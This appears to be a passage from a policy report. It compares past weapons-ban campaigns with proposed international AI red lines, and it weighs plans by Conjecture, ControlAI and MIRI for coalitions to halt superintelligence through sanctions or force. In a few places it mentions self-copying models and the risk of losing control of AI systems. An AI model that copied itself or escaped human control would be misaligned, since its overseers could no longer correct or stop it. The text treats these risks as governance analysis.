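The nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may be more cautious than survey respondents, but the result suggests that a president who broke the taboo could have substantial public support.

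Amitav Acharya (2004) objected that accounts of global norms treat most countries as learners that either accept or resist Western ideas. He argued that governments and local experts "localise" foreign norms by changing them to fit beliefs they already hold. In the 1990s, Southeast Asian governments accepted the European idea of building security through dialogue with rivals because it resembled their own habit of informal consultation. They resisted proposals to intervene in each other's internal affairs because they valued the principle of non-interference.

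Governments are similarly fitting AI rules into existing banking supervision, consumer protection and criminal law. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes that small groups of countries aim for "functional equivalence", in which different national rules produce equally good security and accountability. This would let India and the European Union keep their own legal styles while pursuing the same red line. But each government might also keep just the parts of the red line that require no sacrifice, and only a common test of results would reveal this.

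### Five campaigns

Smaller states have led several campaigns against particular weapons. In the table, "great powers" means the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The dates run from the first proposal or the start of an organised campaign to agreement on a treaty.

| Norm | Leaders | Dates | Great powers outside | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons | Ireland | 1958–1968 | France and China, until 1992 | Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many expected |
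| No blinding lasers | Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross | 1986–1995 | None now; the United States joined in 2009 | Armies have not made them a regular weapon |
| No anti-personnel landmines | Canada and campaigners | 1992–1997 | United States, China, Russia | Large falls in production and trade, now partly reversed |
| No cluster munitions | Norway and campaigners | 2003–2008 | United States, China, Russia | Members destroyed their stocks; Russia and Ukraine have used them heavily |
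| No nuclear weapons | Austria, Mexico and others, with campaigners | 2007–2017 | All five | No nuclear-armed state has disarmed |

In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. So many states abstained that he withdrew his draft. The Soviet Union abstained on a new version in 1959 and the United States on another in 1960, but in December 1961 the Assembly adopted an Irish resolution unanimously. The two superpowers then wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves.

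In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer ever got them, but only partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own. The superpowers could follow Ireland's lead and still keep their weapons. A similar AI treaty would let American and Chinese companies keep their most dangerous models and stop everyone else from acquiring them. The US government might like such a treaty, but for middle powers it would make the June 2026 cut-off permanent.

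The ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging because governments agreed to it before armies had used the weapon widely. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held four meetings at which experts explained what such lasers do to the eye and how sudden blindness affects soldiers. The United States opposed a ban at first, then became a leading supporter but insisted on a narrow rule. The treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes injure eyes. Armies gave up little because they had other ways to disable an enemy.

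Landmines were a harder case, since armies had used them for decades. In 1996, talks under the CCW, a weapons convention that works by consensus, produced only modest limits. That October, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. States that supported a ban negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament bodies, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. By May 1997, about 60 countries, roughly a third of all states, had backed a ban. Britain and France, which both made landmines, came to support it that year, and 122 countries signed in December. This fits the norm life cycle very closely, but Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine ban to develop their theory, so it is not an independent test.

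According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles under the Ottawa Treaty, a total of more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in mine production and a "virtual end" to transfers.

The Mine Ban Treaty influenced even the United States, which never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that until 2024 the United States did not transfer banned mines or produce new ones, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States was also the largest funder of mine clearance. In 2022 it brought its policy close enough to the treaty that Landmine Monitor (2022) removed the country from its list of mine producers, leaving eleven.

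In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Adam Bower argues from cases like this that treaties can have force even when the strongest states oppose them. Reviewing Bower's book of the same name, Birdsall explains that states outside the landmine treaty have to respond to expectations they officially reject. But Bower also found that some of these states seek legal arrangements that would let them keep using mines under narrower conditions.

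The landmine ban inspired the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) notes. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Norway began separate talks in 2007, soon after CCW member states failed to agree on negotiating a ban, and the talks finished in little more than a year. But the norm did not restrain great powers when they wanted the weapons badly enough. Russia used cluster munitions from the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

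The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the best test of the one-third rule. In the negotiations, 122 states voted for the text, and more than 70, over a third of all countries, have since joined. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states have continued to resist disarmament and increased spending on their arsenals. Evidently, a third of the world's states can adopt a norm without starting a cascade among the countries whose behaviour it is meant to change.

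### The return of the landmine

Five countries have since left the landmine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

All five blamed Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said that the country was leaving because of its defence needs but still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims. Ukraine, which had joined in 2005, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

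The United States has also changed course. On 2 December 2025, its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 restrictions on mines and allowed American forces to use them anywhere in the world.

These decisions show that even a successful norm can weaken when the military situation changes. During the original campaign, supporters of the ban argued that landmines had little military value, which was easier to believe in the 1990s than it is now in Poland or Finland. The states that left had also joined late. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) dates Lithuania's ratification to 2003, Estonia's accession to 2004, Latvia's to 2005 and Finland's ratification to 2012, with Poland following. Some of these states may have joined mainly to conform, as the theory expects during a cascade, and so felt less attached to the ban once conforming seemed dangerous.

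The norm has not collapsed, however. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and 162 countries are still bound by the treaty, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The five that left also gave notice and explained themselves, which suggests they thought others cared. But governments on Russia's border now debate the norm openly, so it is no longer internalised, at least there.

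### How AI differs from a landmine

The next table compares these weapons with two targets of proposed AI red lines. The entries are rough judgements.

| Target | Military value | Visible victims | Definition | Checking | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Many, in 1945 | Easy | Possible with inspectors | Little |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Few | Fairly easy | Hard, but armies have little reason to cheat | Little |
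| Landmines and cluster munitions | Moderate | Many | Fairly easy | Easier after use than before | Some manufacturers |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Hard to identify | Hard | Very hard | Many manufacturers and software suppliers |
| Dangerous frontier models | Probably very high | Few so far | Hard | Partly possible | Nearly complete |

Frontier models are closer to nuclear weapons than to blinding lasers in military value, so a ban on building them would face the strongest resistance. Some narrower red lines would restrict armies much less. For example, armies don't need public chatbots that can explain how to make a pathogen.

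Campaigners against landmines showed photographs of people who had lost legs, and collected figures from field hospitals. Most of the proposed red lines for AI have no similar evidence behind them. Someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as someone killed by a piloted one, and a model that copies itself may hurt nobody. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) argued that campaigns succeed most often when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and can easily show who is responsible. A campaign against AI-generated sexual images of children fits this description, but one against AI self-improvement does not. The campaign against blinding lasers also had few victims to show, but most people can imagine going blind far more easily than losing control of an AI system.

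The AI models a rule would cover are also harder to define than landmines. The landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but a rule on models requires a measure of their abilities, and governments have not yet agreed on one.

The landmine ban has no standing inspectorate and depends largely on governments' own reports and on campaigners who investigate new use. This works because mines remain in the ground, where doctors, journalists and clearance teams can find them. Volunteers can also find sexual images or face-search services, but they cannot inspect a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspections can fail even when nearly every state has joined it and hardly anyone defends the weapons. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons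 programme for years after signing.

Private ownership has more mixed effects. Once a government stopped its own army from laying mines, manufacturers had few other customers. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people, so they have much more to lose from a ban and more money to lobby against one. But campaigners can put pressure on a company through its customers and staff, and a company may accept a limit before its government does. Anthropic and OpenAI signed November's Paris declaration, but the United States did not. For frontier AI, a few companies are probably as important as the states that Finnemore and Sikkink called critical.

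### Should campaigners copy the landmine ban?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons borrowed much of their approach from the landmine campaign. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, think this was partly a mistake. The landmine campaign argued that mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and opponents of autonomous weapons have said the same about those weapons. Mines will never be able to make that distinction, but software might, and the argument would then imply that autonomous weapons are acceptable.

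Rosert and Sauer would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Making the machine more accurate would not answer this objection, but the argument may persuade fewer generals, who could reply that firing a shell at a distant trench shows no more respect for the people in it.

In a separate comparison with the campaigns on landmines and blinding lasers, Rosert and Sauer add that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. An army can add it to almost any drone, tank or ship and may use it only for some tasks. They therefore recommend a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force, which would not require negotiators to list forbidden machines. The same approach would suit some civilian red lines. For example, a duty to keep an AI agent under the control of a named person might be easier to write than a ban on "rogue" agents.

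They also advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and challenge its habit of deciding by consensus, since its rules might allow a majority vote. They thought a process outside the CCW would begin with too little support. At the time, only 30 CCW members supported a ban, and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer nevertheless calls regulation "imperative and feasible".

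World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argues for pursuing a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each gave up on the CCW after one failed attempt, but those working on autonomous weapons had stayed for two conference cycles over ten years by the time the article was published. Another five years have since passed, and the review conference in November 2026 again left the decision to consensus. Support for a treaty has grown to 98 states by Stop Killer Robots' count, which is generous.

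By Rosert and Sauer's reasoning, the case for leaving the existing forum is now stronger, because more states would join a separate process. But their point about definition still applies in any forum. A treaty written by willing states could set a standard of human control and make violations more embarrassing, but the cluster munitions ban suggests that it would not stop Russia from ignoring that standard in a war.

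### Where the AI red lines stand

The ban on AI-generated sexual images of children has advanced furthest, because it extends a norm that nearly everyone already accepted. Campaigners could take the same approach to other dangers. A ban on models that help people make pathogens can build on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined. The convention forbids states to develop biological weapons but doesn't limit what a company's model can do, so governments would still have to add that limit.

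The principle of human control over nuclear launches most needs support from the nine states with nuclear weapons, and four of them (the United States, China, Britain and France) have publicly endorsed it. This narrow norm may already be close to internalised. A wider norm covering AI systems that advise the people making launch decisions is still emerging, and several of the same governments oppose it.

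The proposed ban on autonomous weapons without human control is stuck at the tipping point. It has well over 65 supporters, but four critical states, Russia, the United States, Israel and India, do not support a binding ban.

UNESCO's Recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance has the support of 193 states, three times as many as the theory requires, but a norm has not cascaded if states endorse it without changing what they do. The European Union's binding ban on some forms of social scoring is better evidence of acceptance than these endorsements.

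Limits on what models can do, such as carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves, are still at the first stage of becoming norms. Committed campaigners support them, and 32 states have signed the Call for Control, about half the number at which norms begin to reach a tipping point. But those states asked for testing and did not endorse a ban. The critical states are the United States and China. France would also be critical if Mistral developed frontier models, and any country whose companies publish the weights of sufficiently capable models would matter too.

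### Convergence through practice

Norms may also grow out of habits that nobody negotiated. In a 2026 account summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Hodes calls this "convergence through practice" and considers it the most realistic path for AI. Companies and governments make voluntary commitments, which lead to shared methods of assessment and common standards. Eventually customers expect every developer to meet those standards, and the market punishes companies that don't, much as a regulator would.

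AI safety frameworks have already gone from voluntary practice to legal requirement. Anthropic adopted one in 2023, and other companies voluntarily followed. In 2025, California, where most of Anthropic's competitors are based, passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one.

Middle powers can encourage developers to adopt a common evaluation before any law requires it. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas examined. If buyers in these countries all asked for the same kind of evaluation, developers would find it convenient to produce it for everyone. Governments could later write the requirement into law without asking companies to change much.

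Developers and lawmakers have converged on procedures rather than prohibitions. California's law makes developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks but lets them choose the thresholds. Anthropic later dropped the commitment that came closest to a red line, an implied promise to pause. Testing a model is relatively cheap and every competitor can do it, but a company that withholds a profitable model loses a lot of money if others release theirs. Shared habits are therefore unlikely to prevent such releases without an enforceable rule.

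Voluntary practice is also easy to reverse. The United States followed most of the landmine treaty's rules for years without joining, and then Hegseth abandoned them in a memo. Poland, which had joined, could leave the treaty, but it had to explain its reasons and wait six months, and its withdrawal could not have taken effect during a war.

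## Could a coalition enforce a red line without the United States and China?

Disapproval did not stop Russia from using cluster munitions or keep Poland in the landmine treaty. Middle powers could instead try to enforce a red line by penalising countries that cross it. The most detailed plan is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Leicht attributes to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. Under the plan, middle powers would form a coalition to punish any country, including the United States and China, that tries to build superintelligence.

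### The Vassal's Wager

The plan responds to a forecast by the same team, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). The team argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. It predicts that unless governments agree to prevent this, the leader will either dominate everyone else permanently or lose control of its AI systems. A rival that expects to lose may also attack first and start a major war.

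Middle powers cannot win this race, and the team doubts that any of them could stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips and equipment, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the team calls such red lines "hazy and terminal". It would be unclear which experiment crossed the line, and there would be no milder punishment than a nuclear strike.

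Many middle powers may therefore resort to the "Vassal's Wager", the team's term for allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals and then respect its ally's sovereignty, which nothing would force it to do. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would have only a 24 per cent chance of success.

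Forethought's bargain, in which allies help the United States in return for access and guarantees, is a version of this wager with safeguards. Chatham House describes a milder version, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. That could be sensible if superintelligence is far off, because the superpower would still need its allies and they could still change sides. The wager looks much worse if a lead in automated research becomes permanent. The team does not forecast in detail what would happen if progress stalled before then.

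### Penalties fixed in advance

Members of the proposed coalition would limit their own AI development and let others check their compliance. Conjecture and ControlAI would take the rules from an existing proposal, such as the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They add a way to put pressure on countries that stay out.

Once the agreement took effect, members would impose export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Some older treaties also limit trade with outsiders. Since 2000, for example, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members.

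Further penalties would depend on how dangerous an outsider's research became. Members would first tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research crossed each red line and how members would respond, so an outsider would know the penalty for each step. Members would all act together and so share the burden of any retaliation.

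In extreme cases, members could also claim a right to use force by arguing that the research was an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack.

The team hopes that the disadvantages of staying out would increase as the coalition grew. Eventually, the United States or China might see joining first as a way to isolate its rival from almost the whole world.

### A fifth of the world

The agreement would take effect only when its members together had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. This would protect the first governments to sign, since they would not have to impose penalties until they had substantial support.

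The table compares several possible coalitions with this threshold, using 2025 GDP shares from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The shares are based on GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, Japan, Britain and Canada | 18.2% | 7.4% | Fails both tests |
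| All advanced economies except the United States | 24.8% | 9.6% | Fails on population |
| The same, plus Latin America and the Caribbean | 31.9% | 17.7% | Fails on population |
| All advanced economies except the United States, plus sub-Saharan Africa | 28.4% | 24.5% | Passes |
| All advanced economies except the United States, plus India | 33.0% | 27.8% | Passes |
| India and sub-Saharan Africa | 11.8% | 33.1% | Fails on GDP |

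Without the United States, the rich countries have enough wealth to meet the GDP test but fewer than half the people they need to meet the population test. The coalition would need more than 1.6 billion people, based on the United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion worldwide. India would be by far the most useful recruit. India, the euro area and Canada could meet both tests on their own, with 20.9 per cent of world GDP and 23.2 per cent of world population.

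If India stayed out, the advanced economies could meet the population test by recruiting African states with about 70 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's people. They could also meet it with Latin America and the Caribbean plus Nigeria, but nearly every government in the region would have to agree. Measuring GDP at market exchange rates would raise the rich countries' share of the world total and lower India's, so population would remain the harder test for a coalition they led.

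Governments are nowhere near this threshold. Even the Call for Control, which did not ask for a ban, began with 20 states that had about 6 per cent of the world's population. The population rule would give India and large African countries considerable leverage, and they could ask for computing power or other help with AI in return for joining.

### Why voluntary coalitions shrink

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has an incentive to leave the cuts to others. In the simplest model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), ten identical countries acting alone would each set a carbon price only a tenth as high as the price best for the group. A government that abandons a dangerous AI project is in a similar position, because it gives up the possible profits while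 every country becomes safer.

Two countries can both gain by agreeing to consider the damage each does to the other. But each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the group, moving it further from the price any one member would choose for itself. Members are therefore more tempted to leave as the group grows, and in the simplest version of the model only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs, each with a carbon price one-fifth of what would be best for all ten. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox".

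His solution is a club whose members put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his main example, all the other rich countries have agreed to a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining, because it would avoid the tariff and gain from charging it to the remaining non-members.

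In the full model, no region joins without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation. But at $100 a ton, joining is so expensive that most regions would rather pay the tariff, except at the highest rates. A ban on developing superintelligence probably resembles the $100 case, because the leading AI powers would have to give up so much.

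AI penalties would be harder to sustain than Nordhaus's tariff, which benefits the countries that impose it. An embargo on chipmaking equipment would cost the Netherlands much of ASML's business. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid it. A coalition could not count on Washington or Beijing to obey such a law.

### When joining pays

A simple example shows how much retaliation could matter. Suppose a country gains 2 per cent of its GDP a year by staying out of the coalition, because it can develop and trade in AI freely. Exclusion by the whole world would cost it 5 per cent, and exclusion by a coalition with a share *m* of the world economy would cost it 5*m* per cent. Joining pays when 5*m* ≥ 2, so members must make up at least 40 per cent of the world economy.

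At the proposed starting point of 20 per cent, exclusion would cost the country only 1 per cent of its GDP, half of what it would gain by staying out. Until the coalition reached 40 per cent, it would therefore have to rely on countries' fear of superintelligence to attract members. After that, other countries would have an economic reason to join.

Now suppose the United States imposes punitive tariffs on every country that joins, costing each one 1 per cent of its GDP. Joining then costs 3 per cent in total, so it pays only if members make up at least 60 per cent of the world economy. Middle powers could not reach that share without the United States or China. According to IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), those two countries produce more than 42 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates, which leaves less than 58 per cent for everyone else.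 In this example, American pressure costing each member just over 0.9 per cent of GDP would put the tipping point out of reach.

A complete embargo would raise the tipping point even without American retaliation, because members would lose their trade with outsiders. If these losses grew at the same rate, the tipping point would be 70 per cent.

The coalition could bring the tipping point back down by compensating members for their losses, but Nordhaus warns that such payments can make a coalition unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and can change the division by majority vote, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on.

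### MIRI's draft treaty

Supporters of the middle-power plan hope to bring in the United States and China last, but MIRI would start with them. Under its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the two countries would be the first members of the governing council and would persuade or pressure other states to join.

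The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. These limits are strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computation to train as the ban would allow.

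MIRI starts with both the United States and China because a pause by either alone would accomplish little. In 2025, it estimated that if only the United States stopped, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI acknowledges that when it wrote its draft, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept such a treaty, so it proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the plan to military alliances between rivals and quotes Winston Churchill on his willingness in June 1941 to side with almost anyone against Hitler. But by then Britain was already at war with Germany, and Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union, whereas the United States and China would have to cooperate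 against a danger that has not yet harmed either of them.

MIRI argues that its treaty could work even if some countries refused to join. Members would control the supply of advanced chips, and the outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world. They would also offer poorer countries technical help and access to computing power. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or destroy its hardware.

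Better training methods could undermine this strategy. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make this much progress alone. This is plausible because well-equipped laboratories produced the historical trend.

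This argument does not help a coalition of middle powers much, because it depends on the countries outside the treaty having few chips and being unable to make advanced ones. The United States designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China is trying to build every part of the supply chain. The coalition would have to change both countries' policies before they stopped needing its chips and equipment.

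### Pressure on the members

Leicht thinks the middle-power plan gives an honest account of what stopping superintelligence would require, but is politically impossible. This is because it commits a diverse group of countries to an "all-in strategy" with no way to back down, and any member would gain greatly by defecting.

The United States could persuade members to leave one at a time instead of punishing the whole coalition at once. It could offer Japan, for example, access to its best AI models and lower tariffs in return for leaving. The first country to accept would probably get the best terms, so each member would have a reason to leave before the others did.

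American military protection would be even harder to replace. Other members could share the cost of American tariffs, but Canada or Spain could not give South Korea a nuclear deterrent. A government that fears invasion more than superintelligence would struggle to stay in the coalition if the United States threatened to withdraw its troops.

In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors conceded that the first version did not deal with pressure applied to members separately, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. But such penalties might discourage countries from joining, especially those where the opposition could win the next election and want to withdraw. MIRI's draft allows withdrawal, but a departing country would have 12 months to help neutralise its large computing sites, and would still face protective action if it then tried to build superintelligence.

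The same author also argued that leaders who understood the danger would be hard to tempt with cheaper access to American AI, because they would think the best outcome of the race was an American superpower that had effectively dismantled their own state. This is a better answer, but it requires leaders in many countries to share a belief that few have expressed. The Call for Control shows that many are worried about frontier AI, but not that they would endure a trade war with the United States to stop it.

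Leicht expects that middle powers might try to halt AI development if it threatened them badly enough. Countries that supply the chip industry have the means, although he calls using them "economically suicidal". If they acted out of desperation, they would have the determination the coalition needs, but perhaps not enough time to recruit other members.

### Force before an attack

The legal case for the coalition's most extreme measure, military force, is weak. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued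 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A training run would rarely count as an imminent threat. It might last for months, and nobody would know in advance whether it would produce a dangerous system or whether anyone would use that system to attack. Israel argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. In 2004, a UN panel of senior officials and diplomats concluded that states should take threats that were not imminent to the Council. The United States and China could veto any Council action against their own AI projects.

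Supporters of pre-emption can reply that superintelligence might leave no later opportunity to act. *Article XII* of an earlier draft treaty linked to MIRI similarly says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. Some lawyers also treat the lack of another chance to stop an attack as evidence that it is imminent. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, listed this in 2012 as one of several factors, along with the likelihood of an attack, but he was writing about attacks by armed groups.

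Even if the coalition's members agreed on their own definition of an armed attack, the United States and China would still be entitled to treat a strike on their data centres as aggression. A treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it.

### The danger of war

Force could also cause the war that Conjecture and ControlAI want to prevent. In their forecast, a country that is losing the race may attack the leader before it is too late. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expect states to sabotage rival projects with cyberattacks, or even bomb data centres and their power supplies. Delaney examines that paper in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

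If the great powers would do this anyway, a middle-power coalition might reduce the danger by stopping the race earlier. Otherwise, its threat would create a new risk of war. Most coalition members could not strike American or Chinese territory with conventional weapons, and those that could would face nuclear-armed opponents. Cyberattacks would be more feasible, but a government whose data centres were under attack might retaliate before it knew whether the attackers planned to go further.

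The coalition could drop the claim to self-defence and rely on trade penalties. This would make the agreement safer and easier to sign, but the penalties might fail once one of the leading powers thought it was close to winning the race to superintelligence. In the earlier example, exclusion by the whole world cost 5 per cent of GDP. An American president who expected superintelligence to be worth 10 per cent of GDP would accept that loss, and one who expected permanent military dominance might accept a much larger one.

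Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. One author replied to critics that sanctions could still slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to develop military deterrence, which he thought had a good chance of working. But the plan would then depend on force again, and sanctions would not switch off the chips already in American and Chinese data centres.

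The coalition would therefore need to be in place before either superpower thought it was close to superintelligence. The landmine treaty took fourteen months to conclude, even though its members did not have to impose sanctions on the United States.
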